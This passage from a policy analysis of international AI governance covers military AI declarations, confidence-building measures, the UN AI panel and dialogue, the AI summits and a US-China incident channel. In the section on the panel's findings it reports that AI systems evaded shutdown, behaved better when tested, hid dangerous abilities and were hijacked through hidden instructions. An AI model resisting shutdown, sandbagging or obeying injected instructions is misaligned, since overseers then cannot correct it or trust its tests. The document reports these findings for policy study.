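That month, 161 representatives of 60 countries met at the University of Maryland or joined online. GovConExec reports that 14 of the countries had not yet endorsed the text and came as observers. The participants set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the one on assurance, which covered how to define a system's uses, test it and build in safeguards. Austria, Canada and Portugal also served as chairs. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global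 push* (2024) reports plans for another meeting in 2025.

It is unclear whether that meeting took place. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn wrote of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that REAIM take some of it over. Horowitz had promoted the declaration as a Pentagon official, so his use of the past tense suggests that the work has stopped. Endorsers can still follow the text without American help, but the process depended on the US government, which has since turned against such efforts. REAIM is less exposed to a change of government in one country because its hosts rotate, although the third summit ended without any indication of a fourth.

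### Effects on national policy

The clearest evidence of influence would be a defence ministry that changed a rule and credited one of these texts. The better-known national policies mostly have other origins. López Calderón said that Spain took its principles for responsible use from NATO's strategy and expanded them. France created a military AI agency in 2024, but based it on a strategy from 2019. The American declaration spread American practice more than it changed it, since the agenda at the Maryland meeting drew heavily on existing Pentagon policy, including ethical principles adopted during Trump's first term.

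Countries that had no policy may have gained more. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said that REAIM's regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 had made an international debate relevant to regions and individual countries (UNIDIR, 2026). Kenya hosted the African consultations in both years. However, UNIDIR advised all three summit hosts, and its account of the summit does not mention any rule that a government changed as a result.

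Military rules are often secret, so the lack of examples does not prove that the declarations had no effect. Regular public reports from the endorsers of the American text would have helped to show whether they did. Outsiders cannot currently tell, for example, whether the Pentagon's new "AI-first" approach, which extends to "kill chain execution", follows the ten measures. It could, since none of the measures forbids rapid adoption.

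### The charge of bypassing the UN

The declarations have had a more visible effect on diplomacy. The Netherlands and South Korea drew on REAIM for their General Assembly resolutions, and RSIS cites this in reply to those who see REAIM and the UN as competitors. China recommended working through the UN in 2023, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Other governments have worried that initiatives like REAIM fragment the discussion. In A Coruña, Alberto Ucelay of the Spanish foreign ministry insisted that UN debates should take up the summit's conclusions.

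The reply addresses the fear that REAIM will replace the UN, but it is weaker on the complaint about who writes the first draft. Russia was not invited to The Hague, and Mexico objected when the sponsors later brought their term "responsible" into a UN resolution. Supporters can answer that someone has to write a first draft, and that every UN member could propose changes to the resolution or vote against it.

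UN work on military AI has grown since the first REAIM summit, so the summits may need a different purpose. RSIS suggests that a fourth summit focus on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing another text to sign. Horowitz and Kahn would like middle powers to use the meetings to help each other adopt AI safely, without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part.

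## Confidence-building measures in space and cyberspace, and proposals for AI

The states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM text agreed to share information but did not specify what to send, to whom or by when. Confidence-building measures specify such details. Governments have used them for troops and missiles since the Cold War, and more recently for satellites and cyber security. They may be the most that states can agree on for military AI for now. In an interim report published in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters expected measures on new technologies to remain "incremental and non-binding in the near term".

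### What advance notice and a contact point can do

A government that knows little about a rival's forces tends to plan for the worst. If it sees forty thousand soldiers gathering near its border, it has to consider an invasion, and its own precautions may look like preparations for one. European and North American states therefore agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. An exercise that matches its announcement is less alarming than an unannounced one. If it doesn't match, the neighbour has an early reason to ask why, and a contact point lets officials do so before their forces react.

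Under the Helsinki rule, any state could still hold an exercise of 200,000 troops. Confidence-building measures generally don't limit a state's capabilities, and a truthful announcement about one exercise doesn't prove that the state is keeping its other promises. States need inspections to check such claims, and the participants in the European talks added them in 1986.

A government can also abuse the system. In February 2022, Russia said its forces in Belarus were taking part in an exercise, days before it invaded Ukraine from there. Ukraine had asked for an explanation under the European transparency rules and said Russia did not reply.

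Mely Caballero-Anthony, a Singaporean scholar who briefed the Advisory Board, said the central paradox of confidence-building measures is that states need them most when they are least willing to cooperate. The board partly answered this by distinguishing trust, which takes long political effort to build, from confidence, which states can build even while they distrust each other. For example, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, through several military crises.

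### A boat on the wrong side of the border

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat loses its satellite positioning at night and strays two miles into a neighbouring country's waters. A radar operator there sees a fast craft, and nobody is on board to answer the radio. The boat could be lost, spying or packed with explosives. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats, so the last possibility is realistic.

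In one version of the story, the boat's owner had written to the neighbour's contact point three days earlier to say that six unarmed boats would train in a certain area, that each would show a particular pattern of lights, and that any boat that lost its signal would stop. The neighbour's duty officer finds the message, recognises the lights and calls her counterpart. They agree that her coastguard will tow the boat back in the morning.

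In the other version, there was no message. The officer makes the same call, and her counterpart truthfully tells her that the boat is lost, but he would probably say the same thing if it were attacking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officer initially puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. She assumes that the owner of a lost boat would always report a fault and that an attacker would claim one nine times out of ten. After a call reporting a fault, the chance of an attack is still about 18 per cent. Now suppose that a lost boat would match an advance notice nine times out of ten, but an attacking boat only once in ten. A matching notice, without the call, would reduce the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

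The result depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker's actions will rarely match an advance notice. If the owner announces exercises every week and could easily hide an attack among them, the notice helps little more than the phone call. Advance notice is therefore most useful between states that worry more about accidents than about deception.

The contact point is still useful without a notice, because the officer can ask for action instead of an explanation. If the boat turns around or switches on its lights when she asks, that is better evidence than her counterpart's word. If the radio link is down, he can at least agree that her coastguard may disable the boat, which is easier to accept when nobody is on board.

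In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline and an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles or accidental launches. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, and India acknowledged the accident two days later. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but that was due to Pakistani restraint and some luck.

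### Outer space

In July 2013 a group of fifteen governmental experts, including experts from the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus on voluntary measures for outer space. A Russian diplomat chaired the group. The experts recommended that states publish their space policies and major military spending on space, and give notice of launches, dangerous uncontrolled re-entries and manoeuvres that could endanger other spacecraft. They also suggested that states invite foreigners to visit launch sites.

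Such measures suit space fairly well, because other states can check many of the notices. They can detect a launch and track a satellite with radar and telescopes to see whether it moved as its owner announced. But tracking does not reveal the owner's purpose, since a satellite that approaches another may be there to inspect, repair or disable it.

The experts also advised states to avoid destroying spacecraft in ways that leave long-lived debris, and to warn others if they considered such an act necessary. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. The United States said it had received no warning. A Russian diplomat had led the expert group, but its advice was not legally binding.

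Some states responded by asking for limits on what states do, as well as notice. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December the General Assembly called on other states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9. Other states can tell if a state breaks this promise, because the debris is visible.

The Disarmament Commission took up the 2013 report in 2018 and in April 2023 adopted recommendations for putting it into practice. The General Assembly endorsed the recommendations in a resolution and commended the Commission for concluding the item successfully. The agreement counts in the Commission's favour, but experts from the main space powers had already agreed on the measures, so the Commission mostly had to advise states on carrying them out. Its members had no agreed measures on AI to start from when they turned to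 emerging technologies in 2024.

Practice seems to have lagged behind the advice. In 2026, Peter Martinez of the Secure World Foundation told the Advisory Board that space needed pre-launch notifications, transparency about satellite manoeuvres and ways for states to consult, measures much like those the 2013 experts had recommended.

### The cyber directory

For cyber security, the UN relied on an open-ended working group, which was open to every member state and made decisions by consensus. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired it from 2021 to 2025. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) lists the eight voluntary measures that the group agreed, four in 2023 and four in 2024. The right-hand column of the table shows roughly how easily other states could tell whether a government had acted.

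| Measure | Agreed | Evidence that a state has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Name contacts for a global directory and use it | 2023 | The directory lists them, and they answer |
| Continue dialogue and consultations | 2023 | Almost any meeting |
| Share strategies, laws and good practice | 2023 | Published documents |
| Develop and practise such measures together | 2023 | Joint exercises |
| Exchange information on cooperation to build capacity | 2024 | Reports of projects |
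| Hold seminars and training | 2024 | A programme of events |
| Exchange good practice on protecting critical infrastructure | 2024 | Some documents, though many are confidential |
| Work with the private sector | 2024 | Almost any partnership |

A government could claim to follow most of these measures without changing much, and none of them calls for it to disclose what its military hackers can do. A few states proposed transparency about cyber capabilities, but Dominioni notes that the idea received no further support. The group spent most of its effort on the directory, which is the measure that calls for something specific.

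One group of experts mentioned national contacts in 2013, and another proposed a directory of them in 2015. States agreed to set one up in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. According to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), more than 120 states had joined by October 2025, a little over three fifths of the UN's members.

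If a government suspects that an attack on its power grid came through servers in another country, it can look up that country's contacts and write to them directly. The contacts include diplomats, who can judge the political side, and technical staff, who can examine the servers. The state that receives the message decides for itself how to respond.

Directories like this go out of date as officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) recommended that the staff who run them ask regularly for updates, and noted that some already send "ping" messages to measure how quickly people reply. The UN's staff now do this every six months, asking each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A UN official called the December 2024 test successful, according to Digital Watch. It counted 116 participating states and nearly 300 contacts at that point.

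A successful ping shows that somebody reads the messages, but not that this person could reach a minister at night or would admit that an attack came from their own intelligence service. The UN addressed part of this problem in March 2025 with four days of simulation exercises, in which participants practised the diplomatic and technical roles. Even so, 24 hours is a long time to wait if hospitals have lost power, so the limit is better suited to testing whether the address works than to handling a crisis.

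States had several reasons to keep the directory modest. The United States and China were among the states with early doubts, which included concerns about the UN's capacity and budget, overlap with regional networks and respect for sovereignty. Later, some delegations resisted adding a platform for sharing information in real time or a way to settle disputes, and some objected to using the directory to judge other states' conduct. The group's final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), accordingly asks states to keep technical requests "factual and objective". This makes governments more willing to join, but a state may find the directory ill suited to accusing another government of attacking it.

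Dominioni observes that proposals for tests and exercises attracted little support at first, but states accepted them more readily once they served to make the directory of contacts work. Once the directory existed, a delegation that opposed testing it would have had to justify not checking whether the contacts would answer. This observation may be useful for AI.

### What states cut in July 2025

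The working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the successive drafts. The table combines that account with the adopted text.

| Proposal | Main resistance | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A test for when a cyber operation counts as a use of force | Russia, Cuba, Iran and others | The UN Charter's ban on force, without the test |
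| New language on humanitarian law and protecting civilians | Russia, China, Iran and others | An expert passage from 2021, and a note that states had discussed the subject |
| A separate group on international law | The United States, the EU, China and others | Two broader groups |
| Adoption of a checklist for carrying out existing norms | Russia and Iran | Further discussion |
| A measure on access to cyber security products for all states | The Netherlands, the United States, Switzerland and others | A mention among proposals for later |
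| A UN fund to help states build capacity | The United States, with France and Canada cautious about new structures | Further discussion |

In the dispute over a group on international law, the United States feared that some states would use the group to advance new binding obligations, which Russia openly wanted. Egypt replied that the group could produce only draft recommendations, which would still need consensus. Those limits would have protected the United States from a treaty it opposed, but its diplomats might still have had to spend years arguing against one.

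The OEWG's adopted report reaffirms that international law applies in cyberspace, describing it, and in particular the UN Charter, as "applicable and essential". In *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), the advocacy group Global Partners Digital nonetheless objected that the chair had removed earlier consensus language reaffirming this. The objection is fairer on humanitarian law, because the report reflects little of the five years of discussion on it. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), Canada also regretted that the report did not capture the agreement it had seen emerging on international law.

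The eight confidence-building measures remained intact, probably because they did not require states to settle any of these legal disputes. For example, Russian and American officials can answer each other's messages while disagreeing about whether humanitarian law covers a cyberattack.

The report also established a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which takes over the directory. It decides by consensus and is to meet for two weeks a year. One week is for the plenary and the other is for two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building capacity. Global Partners Digital worried that the groups would repeat the plenary's debates and that small delegations could not follow all the discussions. But the mechanism gives states regular meetings at which they can ask why contacts are missing from the directory. The Advisory Board found that measures tend to lose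 participants when they stand alone. It contrasted the UN's reports on military spending, where participation has fluctuated, with the UN's register of arms transfers, which has remained valuable partly because states can coordinate their reports to it with those under the Arms Trade Treaty. Military AI has no permanent body comparable to the Global Mechanism.

### What states could disclose about military AI

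The Advisory Board suggested that measures for military AI could include sharing information, common testing standards, regular dialogues and help for states with less technical expertise. It also mentioned incident notification and crisis channels for new technologies in general. Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR briefed the board on how states might borrow from cyber security, space and biology while protecting their military secrets.

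Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made more specific proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They suggested that states mark autonomous vehicles, keep them out of certain areas and agree on how they should operate near other countries' forces. They also wanted nuclear powers to commit to human control over launch decisions and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles.

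| Proposal | What a state would disclose | Who could check | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing doctrine | When commanders may use AI and who must approve | Anyone can read the policy, but outsiders rarely see whether units follow it | It tells an enemy what the forces will not do |
| Common test standards | How it tests systems, and perhaps the pass mark | Foreign experts could repeat the tests on a demonstration model | The results may reveal when a system fails |
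| Incident notification | What malfunctioned, where and with what effect | The affected state, if the accident crossed a border | It admits fault and advertises a weakness |
| Marking autonomous vehicles | That no human is directly controlling the vehicle | Any ship or aircraft close enough to see the signal | The vehicle becomes easier to find and attack |
| Limits near nuclear forces | That humans decide on launches and that no uncrewed vehicle carries nuclear weapons | Intelligence agencies may see the vehicles, but not the launch software | It gives up a weapon or exposes the command system |

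Sharing doctrine is probably the easiest measure to start with, since many armed forces already publish policies on AI, but it is also the least informative. If a state's public policy requires officers to approve every strike, a neighbour still does not know whether they spend ten minutes or ten seconds on each one. The neighbour would learn more from test standards. A state could agree to a common test method without publishing its results, so others would learn how carefully it looks for faults but not which faults it found.

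To notify each other of incidents, states would first have to agree on what counts as one. A drone that crosses a border clearly does, but a targeting model that wrongly labels a bus and is corrected by an officer may not. A narrow definition would exclude the near misses from which other armies could learn most. Under a broad one, a military that tests its software thoroughly and reports honestly would look worse than one that does neither. States could reduce this problem by keeping reports confidential, or by limiting the duty to accidents that affect another country. The stray drone would qualify, and its owner would have less to lose by reporting it, because the neighbour would already have seen it.

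Marking is easier to check, but the owner controls what a light on a mast signals. Many vehicles can switch between remote control and autonomous operation, and an owner could leave the wrong signal on, by mistake or on purpose. Marking makes most sense in peacetime, when a navy usually wants others to see its boats and avoid collisions, and few navies would keep the lights on in a war.

Horowitz and Scharre modelled their idea of rules for encounters on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. The two navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and they met every year to discuss complaints. Captains could use some common sense in interpreting those rules. An autonomous boat would need them written into its software, and a rival who learned that the boat always gives way could herd it out of an area. So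 a navy might accept the rules but refuse to explain how its boats follow them.

The nuclear proposals go beyond confidence-building because a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles would limit a military capability. Russia would presumably refuse such a ban, since it has been developing one of these vehicles, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

Thompson Chengeta, a law professor on the Advisory Board, warned that minor technical gestures cannot restore trust lost over fundamental legal questions. He may well be right, but the list that India and Pakistan exchange each January suggests that a technical measure can survive where there is little trust. The board as a whole had not decided whether measures for AI should address accidents, deliberate attacks or both, or which actors they should cover. Companies build much of the technology, and a defence ministry cannot report a fault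 that its supplier has not disclosed. The board also feared a two-tier system in which states with little technical expertise could not carry out some of the measures.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors cannot count software the way they count mines or missiles. An army can copy a program to a thousand drones in an afternoon, or replace it as soon as the inspectors leave.

An inspector generally cannot tell what a modern AI model will do in every situation by reading its program, because the model consists largely of numbers set during training. Tests cover only some situations, and a state may refuse access to the model for fear that an enemy will learn to deceive the model.

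Cryptography offers a partial solution. A standard calculation turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, which changes if the file is altered even slightly. Before sending out its boats, a navy could deposit the fingerprint of their software with a neutral body. If a boat later caused an accident, investigators could compute the fingerprint of the software on board and compare the two. A match would show that the boat was running the registered version, and the neutral body would not need to see the software.

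The investigators would still need access to the boat and some assurance that nobody had altered its computer. Even then, they would know which program it was running but not whether the program was safe, since a navy can register a dangerous version. Every update would also need a new fingerprint, so the navy might have to register one each week.

For now, states can more easily check a machine's visible behaviour. A neighbour can observe whether a boat shows its lights, keeps its distance and stops when it loses its signal. These observations would not reveal how the boat selects targets in a war, but they cover many of the peacetime encounters that could start a crisis by accident.

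### The record of the Biological Weapons Convention

In the Disarmament Commission, delegations that doubted voluntary measures pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange reports every year, and in 1991 they expanded what the reports cover. Subjects include high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

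In most years since then, fewer than half of the parties have submitted a report. The share rose above half only in the early 2020s, and in 2023 a little over 100 of about 185 parties reported. Nobody verifies the contents, and many governments allow only other parties to read their reports.

Soviet deception was a more serious problem than the low number of reports. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 while running a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned about the programme largely from defectors, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992. Even if every party had reported every year, the forms would not have revealed a programme that a government was willing to lie about.

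Defenders of the reports can argue that they were meant to reduce suspicion between states that comply, and that catching cheats was a task for inspectors. The parties spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The convention's record therefore shows that voluntary reports cannot replace verification, but it does not show that they are useless. Many of the parties that don't report are small countries that probably have few relevant laboratories, though other states cannot be sure without a report.

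Participation has also improved with practical help. Alex Lampalzer and Daniel Feakes, who work in the convention's small support unit, told the Advisory Board that tailored assistance to states helps, as does making the reports part of states' wider work on the convention. Such help depends on funding, and in 2025 UNIDIR had to return almost $1.4 million to the donor that funded its database of national laws and measures under the convention.

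The cyber directory attracted more states in seventeen months than the biological reports did in more than thirty years. The comparison is uneven, because a ministry can name a contact in an afternoon, while the biological forms require data from laboratories, health officials and the armed forces every year. Yearly reports on military AI would take similar effort, and many governments would probably fail to complete them. Naming a contact point and sending a short notice before an exercise would take much less work, and would have been enough to identify the stray boat.

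## The United Nations dialogue on AI, the AI summits and the US–China channel

Civilian AI raises some of the same fears as military AI, because a model that finds software faults for a bank can also find them for an attacker. But governments have asked less of each other on civilian AI than in the talks on weapons. At the UN they have set up a scientific panel and a yearly discussion, and at a series of summits they have signed declarations. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these efforts includes a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

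### A panel and a dialogue, both civilian

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. It had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them.

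The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which generally objects to UN governance of AI, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead, and two of its members are American.

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year. They may discuss almost anything about civilian AI, including safety, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the gap between rich and poor countries. The resolution does not call for them to adopt anything.

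States tightened the exclusion of military AI as they drafted the United Nations resolution *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The second draft only described the Global Digital Compact as dealing with the non-military domain. In the third draft, the resolution itself did "not touch" military AI. The fourth draft, of July 2025, extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted that wording. It is unclear which governments asked for this.

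The exclusion probably made consensus easier, since states that use military AI did not have to worry about scientists assessing it. It also avoided duplicating the work on autonomous weapons. But the boundary is hard to draw, because the panel can consider how criminals would use a model but not how an army would use the same one. The panel's first report describes Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic, as part of a rapid advance in the ability to attack and defend computers. Within weeks of testing, such models had found many unknown faults, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

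### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) promised in a press release that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is most worried about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It found that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

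Testing may not reveal such behaviour before a company releases a model. Leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would in use or hide a dangerous ability. Developers also design most of the safety tests and choose much of what they show to governments. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late.

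The report also covers harms that have already occurred, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encouraged suicidal users. Attackers could trick AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

The panel's members affirm a "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning not unanimous, and no member has to endorse every point. One scientist therefore cannot block a finding the way one delegate can in the CCW, but readers don't learn which members doubted which passages.

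The report covers disagreement among researchers more fully on some subjects than on others. It includes forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that differ by an order of magnitude. It says that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. But it gives no probability for loss of control and does not present the case of researchers who consider that danger remote. A sceptical government could fairly complain about this, since the report is meant to record disagreements.

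The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. Even so, the panel's report comes close to recommending policies in places. It calls agents a change that "demands action", says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists.

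A useful report could hardly avoid such sentences. If scientists find that no independent party checks the most capable models, readers will infer that one should. The panel leaves open who should do the checking, with what powers and at whose expense, and governments disagree most about those questions.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants, perhaps because several large events took place in Geneva that week.

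Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue has no authority over them. The United States sent White House adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

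Before the meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

The meeting's only joint product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Assembly had decided this in advance when it asked the co-chairs to draft a summary and asked nobody to negotiate a text. A two-day meeting of 3,000 people would have been too short to negotiate one anyway. A negotiated declaration would also have forced governments to decide whether the UN should govern AI at all, and the United States would presumably have refused to sign anything that implied the UN should.

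The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". Participants broadly thought that AI has great promise if its risks are taken into account, that countries need more capacity to develop and govern it, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points are mild, and none mentions loss of control or independent testing. They also don't include the red lines that CADE's *Civil society read‑out report* had asked for in the summary, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse.

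Diplomats can still use the summary. A diplomat who wants the next Dialogue to discuss child safety can point out that the co-chairs found wide support for it, and officials can draw on the summary when they plan an agenda or ask a donor for money. But diplomats cannot call its wording agreed language or use it to accuse another government of breaking a promise, because no government approved the text.

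The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, must also take the summary into account when they hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The Disarmament Commission failed at a similar task. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will have to find wording that governments themselves accept, and the resolution does not say what happens if a government objects. The common understandings are to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

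### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began outside the UN, with a narrower subject. In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of control and risks in cyber security and biotechnology. The United States and China both signed it.

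The next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most detailed text on severe risk. Ministers warned in particular that a model might help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted to work with companies on thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement and gave no public explanation.

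| Summit | What the declaration said on severe risk | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | None among the main AI powers present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Named weapons and evasion of oversight, and called for risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
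| Paris, February 2025 | Listed safety among several aims, without the warning of catastrophe | 62 states | United States and United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Treated secure and trustworthy AI mainly as a basis for wider use | More than 80 countries | None among the main AI powers |

The names of the summits changed along with their subjects. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France an "Action" summit and India an "Impact" summit. The Paris declaration dealt mostly with access, jobs, market concentration and the environment. In New Delhi, governments stressed that people everywhere should share the benefits of AI, and they supported voluntary projects to that end.

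The two governments that refused to sign the Paris declaration had almost opposite complaints. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. A stronger passage on severe risk might have satisfied Britain, but it would have been unlikely to persuade the United States to sign.

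A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although one of its officials, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was compatible with that view because it was voluntary and concerned spreading the technology. It had more signatories than the Bletchley declaration, including both the United States and China, but they agreed to less on AI safety, the original subject of the summits.

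Bletchley's one lasting result on severe risk was a regular scientific report, which the governments there commissioned and Bengio also leads. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers, but the experts had the final say over the content. The report therefore still covered severe risk after governments had largely dropped it from the declarations.

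### Risk first or access first

Governments that want to put access first have a good case. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. A UN agency found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A health minister in one of these countries may see a warning about runaway models as a distant concern of the countries that build them. She may be more interested in systems like the one that helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness.

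The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that states should carry out the commitments they have already made, with financing and measurable progress. This is a reasonable response to a decade of declarations, because a country that gains laboratories and trained officials can use them whether or not governments ever agree on risk.

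Some of that capacity also makes AI safer. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. A government without its own experts cannot find such faults or judge whether a foreign model is safe enough for its hospitals.

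But capacity does not help much with the dangers that the Bletchley summit focused on. If a model in California helped someone create a new virus, people in Eritrea could die of it even if their government had good translation software. Only a few governments can inspect the companies that build such models, and a summit on severe risk at least puts some pressure on those governments. When the agenda also covers jobs, energy and languages, they can report progress on those and avoid the hardest subject. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for a similar reason.

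Wider access can also add to the risk. Many developing countries depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The panel sees advantages in them, since sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign supplier can withdraw the model. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model once it is public, so meeting a government's demand for the most capable models in this form would be hard to reverse.

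The two priorities therefore conflict more over how freely to release the most capable models than over training officials. They also compete for time at a two-day meeting. Countries do not divide neatly into rich and poor on this, because the United States, like many developing countries, now talks mostly about adoption, though it has a commercial interest in it.

China and the United States have both begun to offer other countries access to AI on their own terms. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A few weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement on AI opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. A smaller state may get more computing power from one of these groups than from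 the UN, but it may have to accept the sponsor's technology and some of its politics.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the follow-up in Switzerland the next year as a disappointment for the Americans. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, which China regarded as an attempt to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. This suspicion was not unreasonable, since American controls were restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

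The US and China still agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons in November 2024, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It reconsidered in the spring of 2026, when a new model, Mythos, alarmed officials in both countries and apparently did more to revive the talks than the earlier declarations had.

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except for the name.

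| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

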